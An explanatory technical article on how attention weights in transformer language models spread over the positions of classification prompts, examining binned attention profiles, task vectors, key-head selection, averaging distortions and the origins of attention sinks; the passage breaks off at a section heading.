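# How attention spreads over the positions of a classification prompt in language models, and what it shows about predictions

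## Attention weights and how they are averaged over a prompt

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. To use it as a classifier without extra training, someone writes a prompt that ends where a label belongs and takes the most likely label as the answer. Most language models today are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. As a transformer processes a prompt, it computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much information passes from each position to each later one. Researchers can extract these weights, average them and plot them against position. The resulting chart shows how much attention each position received, but not necessarily which positions decided the label.

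### From prompt to label

A tokenizer splits the prompt "This film is a delight. Sentiment:" into about eight tokens: *This*, *film*, *is*, *a*, *delight*, the full stop, *Sentiment* and the colon. Many models also add a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which has no content of its own, before every text. Llama and Mistral models do this and Qwen and Pythia models do not, according to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026). With the BOS token, the prompt has nine positions.

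The model starts by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This is the first version of the position's hidden state, the running vector that every layer updates. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the experiments of Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, has 32 such layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. The layer adds their outputs to what was there before:

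$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} o_i^{l,h} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the hidden state of position $i$ after layer $l$, $o_i^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$, and $m_i^{l}$ is the output of the feed-forward network. Since layers only add, the hidden state at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. This point is central to the account of these models in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

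After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final position, the colon, by a matrix that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. If *positive* gets a higher probability than *negative*, the model has classified the review as positive.

When the model predicts the label, the information it needs must already be in the colon's hidden state. That hidden state began as the vector for a colon, which is the same whether the review is positive or negative. Feed-forward networks process each position separately, so any information about the film must have reached the last position through attention heads. This is a good reason to look at attention weights, and it explains why people keep doing so.

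### What one head computes

A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per position: a query, a key and a value vector. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together determine how well the two positions match. The value vector is the information that the head copies from position $j$. The match is a dot product divided by the square root of the vectors' length $d$:

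$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The division only controls the size of the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without it, their typical size would grow with $d$, and large scores push nearly all the weight onto a single position.

The head then applies a causal mask, which sets every score with $j > i$ to minus infinity, because a model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. In the example, *film* can draw on BOS, *This* and itself, but not on *delight*. The first position can draw only on itself, and only the final colon, the last of the nine positions, can draw on the whole prompt.

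The head then converts the remaining scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} = 1$$

The output of the head is the sum of the value vectors, each scaled by its weight:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

(In a full model a fourth matrix maps the result back to the width of the hidden state; $v_j$ here includes that step.)

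Suppose that for one head, at the final colon, BOS has a score of 4, *delight* has a score of 3 and the other seven positions have a score of 0. The softmax gives a weight of 0.67 to BOS, 0.25 to *delight* and about 0.01 to each of the rest. If the review is changed so that no word in it matches this head's query, and the score at the position of *delight* falls from 3 to 0, the weight on BOS rises to 0.87 and every other position gets 0.016. BOS has the same score as before and is no more relevant, but its weight is larger because the score at the other position fell.

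The attention weights in a standard head sum to 1, so the head must assign its full weight even when no token is relevant to its query. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) treats this as a structural gap in standard attention. In such cases, trained models usually place the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Some designs close the gap by adding a constant or a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. Everything below assumes standard attention.

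Each layer contains many heads, each with its own matrices, so the same colon can have very different rows of weights in different heads. Vaswani's original design had eight heads per layer, on the grounds that a single head would average different kinds of information together. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads across its layers.

### Two kinds of classification prompt

The prompt about the delightful film is zero-shot, meaning that it contains the text to classify and an answer cue but no examples. Yang and colleagues used the same form for SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences. Their template has the sentence first, then the word "Sentiment" and a colon. The text fills the beginning and middle of the prompt, and the cue comes at the end. The model predicts the label from the position of the cue's last token.

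A few-shot prompt begins with demonstrations, which are worked examples with their labels. A prompt with two demonstrations might read: "A waste of two hours. Sentiment: negative. Warm and very funny. Sentiment: positive. This film is a delight. Sentiment:". The text to classify is near the end, the cue "Sentiment:" appears three times, and label words appear in the middle of the prompt, where a zero-shot prompt has none.

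Adding eight demonstrations to the prompt also raised Llama3-70B's accuracy from 2.5% with zero-shot prompts to 82%, on average over the tasks that Yang and colleagues tested. A score of 2.5% is far below guessing on a two-way task. It is possible only because the most likely next token may not be a label. After "Sentiment:", for example, a line break or some other word may be more probable than either label. An experimenter can avoid this by comparing only the probabilities of *positive* and *negative*. The method for reading the label from the model's output has to be settled before it is clear what "what drove the label" means.

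### The binned profile

For each prompt, an attention head produces a row of weights for every position. Prompts differ in length, so they need a common scale before a whole test set can be shown in one chart. The usual solution is to divide every prompt into the same number of segments. Yang and colleagues used eight, each with an eighth of the tokens, rounded to a whole number.

Call the sum of the weights that fall on a set of positions the attention mass of that set. Let $B_b(x)$ be the positions in bin $b$ of prompt $x$, let $n_x$ be its last position, let $S$ be the set of heads under study (each identified by its layer $l$ and number $h$), and let $N$ be the number of prompts. The binned profile is then

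$$P_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(l,h)\in S}\;\sum_{j \in B_b(x)} a^{l,h}_{n_x,\,j}(x)$$

Each bar of a binned profile is the sum of the attention weights inside that bin, averaged over heads, layers and prompts. Averaging rows that each sum to 1 gives another row that sums to 1, as *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) writes out for the heads of a single layer. The bars therefore also sum to 1, so one can grow only if others shrink. With eight bins, a head with no preference among them would give each 12.5%. If the first bin takes 60%, the other seven average under 6% each, however important their contents are.

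*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) points out that, under near-uniform attention, a longer segment collects more attention mass just because it is longer. It corrects for this by dividing each segment's mass by the segment's share of the tokens. Equal bins largely avoid the problem because they all have the same length.

Bins of equal length ignore the prompt's content. In a zero-shot prompt of 40 tokens, each bin has five tokens, so the last one holds the two tokens of the cue and the final three tokens of the review. In a few-shot prompt with eight demonstrations, each about as long as the text to classify, the last bin holds that entire text, the cue, and the end of the final demonstration with its label. High attention on the last bin therefore means different things for the two prompts. *RAVE* (2026), a study of models that take images along with text,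 groups positions by role instead, summing the attention mass separately over the system prompt, the image, the question and the answer so far. Each bar then represents one role, but the groups differ in length.

### Choices behind the chart

The formula above uses only the final-token row, the weights that the last position assigns, since the model predicts the label from there. Many studies instead average over all rows, replacing $a_{n,j}$ by $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} a_{ij}$, which can change the result substantially. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over every position it can attend to, in a prompt of sixteen tokens divided into eight two-token bins. On the final-token row, each bin gets 12.5%. Averaged over all rows, the first bin gets 36% and the last gets 1.2%. This difference comes entirely from the causal mask, because nearly every row can assign weight to the early positions,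 and the early rows have few positions to divide their weight among. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) partly corrects for this by averaging each position's weights only over the rows that can attend to it.

The choice of heads and layers can change the average just as much. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured where attention goes in Mistral-7B, pooled over all 1,024 heads and 100 stretches of text of 2,048 tokens each. Sixty percent of the attention fell on sink positions, above all in the early layers. About half of the remainder went to the reading position and those near it, and a third of the heads carried half of that remainder. These texts were not classification prompts, but the results suggest that an average over all heads will tend to be high at the start and at the end whatever the task. Averaging can also hide a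 specialised head. If one head out of 1,024 puts 0.9 of its weight on *delight* and determines the label by itself, it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the average weight on that word.

Averaging over layers can also hide where a difference occurs. Peng and colleagues counted how often a head in Llama-3.1-8B gives the first position more than 0.3 of its weight. Over all layers, the figure was 93.7% with the BOS token and 89.4% without it. The difference comes from the first two layers, and leaving them out gives 95.4% in both cases.

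Leaving BOS out of a chart can change the other bins even though the model's weights stay the same. If BOS holds 0.6 of the mass and a later bin holds 0.1, dropping BOS and rescaling raises that bin to 0.25. Removing BOS from the model's input can change the weights themselves. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the same count fell from 87% to 2% when Peng and colleagues did this. The "first token" in a chart may therefore be BOS for one model and the first word of a review for another.

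With fewer bins, each bar covers more tokens. In a 40-token prompt with eight bins, the first bar combines BOS with the first four tokens of the review, so it doesn't show which of them received the attention. Published descriptions often omit some of these choices. Yang and colleagues describe the bins and the averaging over prompts, but not which rows they used or how they treated BOS.

Averaging attention over prompts also loses text-specific information, whatever settings are used. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) averaged attention over all rows and heads in 67 open models, on 850 documents, and scaled each weight by the length of the vector the head writes from that position. Before comparing models, they subtracted the average within each of 50 position bins. The remaining values for one model had a rank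 correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, but only 0.02 when the consensus came from a different document. The text-specific part of attention is therefore in the differences between neighbouring tokens. A binned profile discards these differences and keeps the bin averages that the study subtracted.

### What a tall bin might mean

The formulas already give some reasons to doubt that a tall bin means this part of the input drove the label. A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights, so a large weight on a very short vector barely changes the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists this as the basic limitation of relying on weights alone. Also, heads above the first layer take hidden states as input rather than words. By layer 20, the hidden state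 at the full stop after *delight* may contain information that lower layers copied from that word, so a head that puts weight on the full stop can be using the content of the review.

There is, however, some evidence that attention tracks influence, even though researchers have disputed its use as an explanation for years. For the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Maiorca and colleagues compared each token's average attention with the sensitivity of the model's output scores to small changes in that token's vector. Over 85 documents the rank correlation was a respectable 0.635, or 0.534 with plain unscaled weights. But they computed this correlation, too, after subtracting the position bins, so it supports comparisons among tokens in the same stretch of text but does not test whether the overall level of attention in a bin tracks influence.

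Testing whether a bin of prompt positions affects the prediction requires intervening on it. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) plots attention in three layers for a labelling task with an instruction of about 1,850 tokens. Attention from the position where the model produces its answer was concentrated on the opening task statement and the closing format rule, with little on the label criteria in between. This does not show that the criteria had little effect on the answer. The paper calls these profiles descriptive and tests the instruction's effect by masking, which cuts off the model's access to part of its input. Masking the instruction lowered accuracy, but because the mask covered the whole instruction, the result does not show whether the label criteria contributed.

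## An eight-bin profile of film-review prompts in eight open-weight models

Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, is mainly about task vectors, which make a model perform a task without demonstrations in the prompt. The paper uses attention profiles only to describe the heads that make use of a task vector. The profiles are still a convenient case because the paper gives the same eight-bin chart for eight models, on the same film-review prompts and for two groups of heads in each model. Heads picked at random concentrate on the first token. "Key heads", which Yang and colleagues picked for their influence on the prediction, give more of their attention to the last bin.

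Whether the profile shows that the end of the prompt drives the label depends on how the key heads were picked and what the last bin contains.

The models are Llama2-7B and 13B, Llama3-8B and 70B, Llama3.1-8B, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, where B stands for billions of parameters. All are open-weight, so anyone can download them and read out their attention weights. They date from 2023 and 2024. Six of the eight come from Meta, so agreement among the eight is weaker evidence than it would be if each came from a different developer.

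### Task vectors

The hidden state at the last position, the colon after "Sentiment", is different when labelled examples come before it. A task vector is an attempt to capture that difference in a single vector. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) credits the discovery to two groups working independently, Hendel and colleagues in 2023 and Todd and colleagues in 2024, and describes the usual method. For a task such as giving the opposite of a word, a researcher writes many few-shot prompts with an arrow between each word and its answer, takes the hidden state at the arrow in one layer, and averages it over the prompts. Adding this average to the hidden state of a zero-shot prompt can make the model give opposites without demonstrations.

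Yang and colleagues train the vector instead of extracting it. They freeze the model, add a vector $\theta$ to the hidden state at the last position of a zero-shot prompt, and adjust $\theta$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the correct label. In Llama3.1-8B they added it at layer 16 of 32 and got an average accuracy of 83.5% over seven tasks, against about 38% and 37% for two kinds of extracted vector. In Llama3-70B a trained vector reached 78%, not far below the 82% that eight demonstrations gave.

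Each task has one vector, so every SST-2 review gets the same $\theta$, which can't carry information about whether a particular review is positive. Much of its effect seems to be to make the model answer with a label at all. When Yang and colleagues converted a vector trained at layer 24 of Llama3-8B directly into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all variants of *positive* and *negative*. Vectors from early layers gave mostly unrelated fragments, as did those from late layers in Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B. A vector trained to make the model name capital cities scored 0% on SST-2.

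Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They fitted a linear map that predicts the change in the last layer from the added vector, and used it to build a substitute vector that should raise the scores of *positive* and *negative* together. On SST-2, the substitute was about as accurate as the trained vector at most layers. Raising the scores of both label words is evidently enough for high accuracy, provided the model already has the information to choose between them.

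### Choosing and removing the key heads

With $\theta$ in place, Yang and colleagues scored every head in the later layers. In the notation used above for a head's output, with $n$ as the last position, the score is

$$\text{score}(l,h) = \left| o_n^{l,h} \right| \cdot \left| \frac{\partial p(y \mid x, \theta)}{\partial o_n^{l,h}} \right|$$

The first factor is the size of the head's output at the last position. The second is the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the correct label's probability is to a small change in that output. The key heads are the 10% with the highest scores. Llama3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, which makes about fifty key heads.

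This score is only a rough guide to a head's effect. To a first approximation, removing a head changes the probability by the dot product of its output and the gradient, and a dot product can be zero even when both vectors are large. With an output of (1, 1) and a gradient of (0.1, −0.1), the score is 0.2 but the estimated effect is zero. The absolute values also discard the sign, so a head that lowers the probability of the correct label can rank as high as one that raises it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, makes this objection to studies that rank heads by the size of their effect, and separates "writers" from "cancellers". (A function vector is a task vector built by adding up the outputs of selected heads.)

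The head score also combines two effects, because $p(y)$ is the probability that the next token is any label word, multiplied by the probability of the right label given that it is one. Suppose the combined probability of the two label words rises from 0.02 to 0.9, and *positive* keeps four fifths of it. The probability of *positive* then rises from 0.016 to 0.72, although the preference between the labels hasn't changed. A head can therefore score highly by making a label word more likely, whatever the review is like. This is probably not the only effect, because adding $\theta$ also moved the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect labels, which Yang and colleagues tracked, closer to its few-shot course.

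To check that the key heads matter, Yang and colleagues set the outputs of these heads to zero and compared the result with zeroing an equal share of randomly chosen heads. In all eight models, accuracy fell much more without the key heads. The paper shows the sizes of these drops only as bars. A summary of the paper on the site Papernotes gives accuracies for Llama3.1-8B of 83% with all heads, 78% without the random heads and 51% without the key heads. These figures need some caution because the summary swaps two columns in another table.

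The ablation is good evidence that the key heads, as a group, contribute to accuracy, but much weaker evidence about which positions matter. If a head puts 70% of its weight on the last bin and 30% on the review, zeroing its output removes both contributions, and the accuracy drop could come from either.

### Random heads and key heads

Yang and colleagues first plotted the attention weights token by token for a single SST-2 prompt, averaged over the key heads and, for comparison, over the same number of random heads. In every model, the random heads showed a clear attention sink at the first token, while the key heads had a weaker sink and put more weight on the final tokens. To check that this held beyond one prompt, they repeated the measurement over the whole SST-2 test set, grouping token positions into eight bins. In all eight models, the key heads again gave a higher share of their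 attention to the last bin than the random heads did.

The bin values appear only as bars, without printed numbers. The bars show that attention is higher at the end of the prompt than at the start, but not how many times higher.

The explanation that Yang and colleagues offer is that many random heads do almost nothing on a given prompt and place their weight on the first token by default, while the key heads attend to the end and can therefore use the task vector. That is plausible, but the selection method could produce much of the same contrast. They added $\theta$ at the last position, and because of the causal mask no earlier position can draw on the last one. The hidden states at all other positions therefore stay exactly the same, in every later layer. In the first layer after the addition, a head's output at the last position becomes

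$$o_n' = \sum_{j<n} a'_{nj}\, v_j + a'_{nn}\,(v_n + W\theta)$$

where $W$ stands for the matrices that turn a hidden state into a value vector and $a'$ are the attention weights with $\theta$ present. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step.) The vector itself enters only in the last term, multiplied by the weight that the last position gives to itself. A head with almost no weight there can still respond to $\theta$, because the change in the last position's query can shift its weights among the other positions. It cannot copy $\theta$, though.

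Yang and colleagues give evidence that copying is the main route. They passed $\theta$ through the value matrices of all later heads, summed the results, rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$ and substituted it for the original vector. In Llama3.1-8B this restored much of the gain in accuracy, far more than doing the same with the feed-forward networks. The reconstruction through the heads also worked in four other models but failed in Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-70B. Where copying dominates, the heads that matter for using $\theta$ will tend to attend to the last position, which is always in the last bin.

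The score also favours heads with a weak sink. Its first factor is the size of the head's output. Heads that put most of their weight on the first token usually have small outputs, because the value vector there tends to be short, so they will seldom reach the top 10%. The selection method should therefore partly explain both the low first bar and the high last bar of the key heads, but how much of the contrast it accounts for is unknown.

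Choosing heads with the vector at a different position could help to settle this. Trained vectors also work at the fourth token of the prompt, with an average accuracy of 78.4% in Llama3.1-8B, only five points lower than at the last position. If heads chosen with the vector there still favoured the last bin, the selection effect would look minor. If their attention moved to the bin with the fourth token, the tall last bar would mostly reflect the vector's position. Yang and colleagues do not report key heads for this setting.

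The difference between the key heads and the random heads may also come partly from their layers. The largest group of key heads is in the layers just after the one where $\theta$ enters, and Yang and colleagues do not mention matching the random heads to them by layer. They also do not say whether $\theta$ was present when they recorded the attention weights for the profiles, which matters because $\theta$ can change the weights directly.

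### What is in the last bin

SST-2 reviews are short, so the cue "Sentiment:" can take up most of the last bin. In a prompt of 16 tokens, each bin has two tokens, so the last bin contains the cue and nothing else. At 24 tokens it has room for one token of the review, which is often the closing full stop. Several words of the review fit into the last bin only when the prompt is a good deal longer. (This counts *Sentiment* as one token. A tokenizer that splits the word leaves even less room.)

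For many of these prompts, a tall last bar means that the head attends to the template, which is the same for every review. A reader who sees the chart without the template could easily mistake this for a recency effect, in which the model gives special weight to the final words of the review.

In Llama3.1-8B, however, all the key heads are in the second half of the model, where the hidden states at the cue can already hold information about the review. A key head that attends to the cue may be using that information. Alternatively, it may be using mainly $\theta$, while information about the review reaches the last position through other heads or through the smaller weights the key head gives to earlier bins. Both cases produce the same profile.

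### Distortions from bins and rows

Some features of a binned profile come from how the chart is calculated. The table below shows this for two invented heads and a 24-token prompt split into eight bins of three tokens. One head spreads its attention evenly over every position it can attend to. The other, when attending from the last position, puts 60% of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly. The values are percentages of attention mass, calculated rather than measured.

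| Bin | Even head, final-token row | Even head, average of all rows | 60% on token 1, final-token row | 60% on token 1, with token 1 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 36.8 | 63.5 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 14.9 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 13.0 |

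In the head with 60% on the first token, the other 23 tokens share 40%, or 1.74% each, so the first bin gets 60 + 2 × 1.74 = 63.5% and every other bin gets 5.2%. The opening of the prompt therefore appears on the chart to receive twelve times as much attention as any other part, even though the second and third tokens get exactly as much as any later token. If the first token is dropped and the rest are rescaled to 100%, the first bin has the lowest bar, at 8.7% against 13.0%, only because it has two tokens left and the others have three.

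Both versions are accurate, but neither shows that the head treats all tokens after the first alike. A separate bar for the first token would show this. It would also make the models easier to compare, because the first bin holds the BOS token and some review words in Llama3.1-8B but only review words in Qwen2.5-32B.

Rounding adds a smaller distortion. When a 20-token prompt is split into eight bins, some bins hold two tokens and others hold three. A head that attends equally to every token then gives 10% of its attention to each two-token bin and 15% to each three-token bin. Most of this should average out over a test set with many different prompt lengths.

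The choice of rows has a much larger effect, as in the earlier sixteen-token example. At position $i$, an even head gives a weight of $1/i$ to each of the $i$ positions it can attend to. Averaged over all $n$ rows, position $j$ therefore receives

$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

The sum has $n$ terms for the first position and one for the last. Adding up the values for the positions in each bin gives the second column of values in the table. As prompts get longer, the share in the first eighth approaches 38.5% and the share in the last eighth approaches 0.8%.

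Averaging over all rows also caps the last bin at 12.5%, because only the positions inside that bin can attend to it, and they make up an eighth of the rows. For example, a head where each position attends only to itself puts all of the final-token row's attention in the last bin. Averaged over all rows, however, each bin gets 12.5%, which is the same profile that the even head has on the final-token row.

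Yang and colleagues most likely used the final-token row for their charts. They describe a "high concentration in the final bin" for the key heads, which a plain average over all rows could hardly produce. If they did use that row, the causal mask did not create the tall first bar of the random heads, and that bar reflects a real tendency to attend to the start of the prompt.

### Averages that match no head

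Suppose that head A puts 93% of its attention on the first bin and 1% on each of the other seven, while head B puts 93% on the last bin and 1% on each of the others. Neither head compares the beginning of the prompt with the end, but their average looks like the profile of a head that does, with 47% on the first bin, 47% on the last and 1% on each of the six between them. Two heads that each had this profile would give the same average.

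The difference matters when someone uses the chart to predict the effect of an ablation. If head A writes almost nothing and head B writes the information that decides the label, removing A leaves the prediction unchanged, while removing B can change it. If both heads split their attention between the two ends, the chart gives no reason to expect such a difference. The average alone can't distinguish the two cases, but standard deviations or a plot of individual heads would.

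The same problem can arise within the key heads. In five of the eight models, including Llama3.1-8B, these heads form two clusters, one just after the layer where $\theta$ enters and one in the last layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first cluster takes up the vector and the second turns its effects into an output. The two clusters may well attend to different positions. Heads in the first could produce most of the last bar while heads in the second spread their attention over the review, or the other way round. Llama2-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B have no second cluster, so a similar bar in those models may average over a different mix of heads.

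## The large share of attention on the first token

The large share of attention on the first token that Yang and colleagues found in randomly chosen heads is common across language models. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, measured it in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 350 million parameters, on web pages from the C4 collection. They call each row of weights in each head a query-head pair. The first token had the largest weight in 76% of these pairs and received 52% of all attention. GPT-2 doesn't add a BOS token, so the first token was whatever word or word fragment began the text.

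These figures cover all rows, so the causal mask accounts for part of them. If a head attends evenly to a text of $N$ tokens, the first token's average share is $H_N/N$ by the earlier formula, where $H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$ is the $N$th harmonic number. For 1,024 tokens, the longest input GPT-2 accepts, this baseline is 0.73%. If the test texts were that long, the first token received about seventy times the baseline. The baseline is higher for shorter texts, but it is still only 7.4% at 64 tokens, so the mask alone can't explain a share of 52%. The same baseline applies to the 76%, because the first token would be the top position in $H_N/N$ of the rows if every row picked its top position at random.

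The baseline matters much more for short classification prompts, as these calculated values show.

| Tokens in the prompt | Even share of the first token, average of all rows | Even share, final-token row |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 31.4% | 11.1% |
| 24 | 15.7% | 4.2% |
| 64 | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

A head that treats all positions alike would give the first token almost a third of the averaged attention in the nine-token prompt about the delightful film. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, allow for this by dividing the first token's measured share by the share such a head would give it over the same rows.

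### Naming and measuring the sink

Papers from 2019 described the pattern as "null attention" or a "no-op". Xiao, Tian and colleagues named it the "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), while trying to save memory. A model that processes a long text stores the key and value vectors of all earlier positions, and one obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones.

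Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that follow. Perplexity was 5,158 when the model kept only the latest 1,024 positions in memory, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, so the model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but which tokens made little difference.

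Removing these positions does so much damage because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to 1. In the earlier nine-token example, removing BOS raises the weight on *delight* from 0.25 to 0.74. If no word in the review matches the head's query, removing BOS raises the weight on each of the other eight positions from 0.016 to 0.125. The head had added almost nothing from the review, but now it adds an average of all the review's words at full strength. A large change in the prediction after removing the first token is therefore not evidence that the label depended on information stored there.

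The attention sink also appears in short texts. Xiao and colleagues averaged attention scores over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each, about the length of a short film-review prompt. In Llama-2-7B, layers 0 and 1 attended mostly to nearby tokens, while all later layers attended heavily to the first token.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) averaged each head's weight on the first token over all rows and counted the percentage of heads where this average exceeded 0.3. (Peng and colleagues' counts, described earlier, use the same threshold.) On ordinary text of 64 tokens, 99% of the heads in Llama3-8B exceeded this threshold, as did 97% in Mistral-7B. On random tokens, the figures were 91% and 75%. The subject of the text made almost no difference. Since most heads show a sink even on random tokens, the sink is mostly not a response to the text's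 meaning.

When Gu and colleagues repeated a single token 64 times, the large share of attention on the first token did disappear in the Llama and Mistral models, where no head passed the threshold. These models encode only the distance between tokens, so identical tokens produce identical hidden states, and nothing distinguishes the first position from the others. GPT-2 XL adds a different vector at each position, and 62% of its heads still passed.

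The count depends on the length of the text, so Gu and colleagues fix the length at 64 tokens. At nine tokens or fewer, even a head with no preference gives the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average, and would count as having a sink. Another criterion is too strict for short prompts. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a token a sink if its total attention exceeds the average token's total by a large factor, such as 1,000. Each token's row of attention weights sums to 1, so the average total is 1 and no total can exceed the number of tokens. With a factor of 1,000, a prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer can't contain a sink.

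The sink develops during training. Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters, for 20,000 steps. The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew. With much less training data, it never appeared.

### How the sink forms

The first position can attend only to itself, so its output in every head is its own value vector, while later positions receive mixtures of value vectors. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the consequences through Llama-2-7B.

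**Averaging.** Suppose that the value vectors vary independently from text to text, with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of a head's output at position $i$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(o_i) = \sigma^2 \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^2$$

The variance of an attention head's output equals $\sigma^2$ at the first position but only $\sigma^2/i$ at position $i$ if the head attends evenly, so later outputs are closer to a common average than the first. Li and colleagues found this decline in variance in layer 1 of the model, using random tokens.

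**One very large number.** The feed-forward network in the same layer contains a few units with exceptionally large weights. One of them responds strongly to the first token's hidden state and barely to those of other tokens. Its output goes to only a few of the numbers in the hidden state, including number 2533. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found extreme values in this place in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Such values can be 100,000 times larger than the rest and stay nearly constant whatever the input. In Llama-2-7B, they occur at the first token and also at the first full stop or line break.

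Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the extreme values to a single number in the input vector of this kind of feed-forward network. The number's index in the vector is fixed for each model. The extreme values appear when the number is large enough or, in some models, small enough.

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the extreme value persists through later layers. Before a head computes its keys, the model rescales each hidden state to a standard size. In layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the largest number in the first token's rescaled state was 263 times the average. Because this number dominates the state, the key computed from it is almost the same vector in every text.

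**A match with most queries.** A dot product depends on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them:

$$q_i \cdot k_1 = |q_i|\,|k_1| \cos\theta$$

In Llama3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is shorter than other keys. The key's scores are still high because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries. The softmax turns these high scores into a large share of the attention weight.

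Li and colleagues tested the account by intervening on a later position. When they stopped the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, that token became a new sink. They got the same result by pushing that position's head outputs further from the average, but not by just making the output vectors longer. Both successful interventions also created sinks in Llama-3-8B.

This is strong evidence that missing the averaging step can produce a sink in these models. The role of variance is less clear. A BOS token is the same in every text, so its variance across texts is zero, which is why Li and colleagues measured variance on random tokens. In a single prompt, the feed-forward network can respond only to its input vector, so the relevant property is probably that vector's distance from the usual average.

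### A different route in GPT-2

GPT-2 arrives at the same pattern another way, as Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show. Its heads add a learned bias vector $b$ to every query, which splits the score into two parts (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$):

$$(W_q x_i + b) \cdot k_j = (W_q x_i) \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j$$

The last term doesn't depend on $i$, so a position whose key points in the same direction as $b$ gets a higher score from every position that can attend to it. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector. The first feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into three extreme values, and the key matrices of later heads convert these into a key that points along $b$.

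Ran-Milo and colleagues measured attention to the first token on 300 inputs cut to 40 tokens, a third of them SST-2 film reviews. They averaged the attention weight from tokens in the second half of each input to the first position, over all heads in layers 4 to 11. If a head spread its attention evenly over the available positions, the first position would get 3.4% on average.

| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on the first position |
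|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Zero the first token's own vector | 56.1% |
| Remove the query bias | 25.1% |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme values | 36.7% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 1.7% |

The sink here depends heavily on the first token's position vector and hardly at all on which token it is. When Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced that vector with the second position's, the sink almost disappeared, even though the first token still attended only to itself. In Llama-2, blocking a token from attending to earlier positions was enough to create a sink. The replacement result conflicts with extending the Llama-2 account to all models.

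Models also don't generally need position vectors to develop a sink on the first token. Kaul and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with and without position encoding. The first token received the most attention in 33% of query-head pairs with position encoding and 20% without it. The released GPT-2 relies on its position vectors, but models trained without them learn to attend to the first token in another way. Ran-Milo and colleagues draw the same conclusion, noting that other models have sinks without a query bias.

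The training data can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink shifted to the second token. The first token was still the only one that missed the averaging step, so in these small models, missing that step did not by itself determine where the sink formed.

### Whether the extreme values come first

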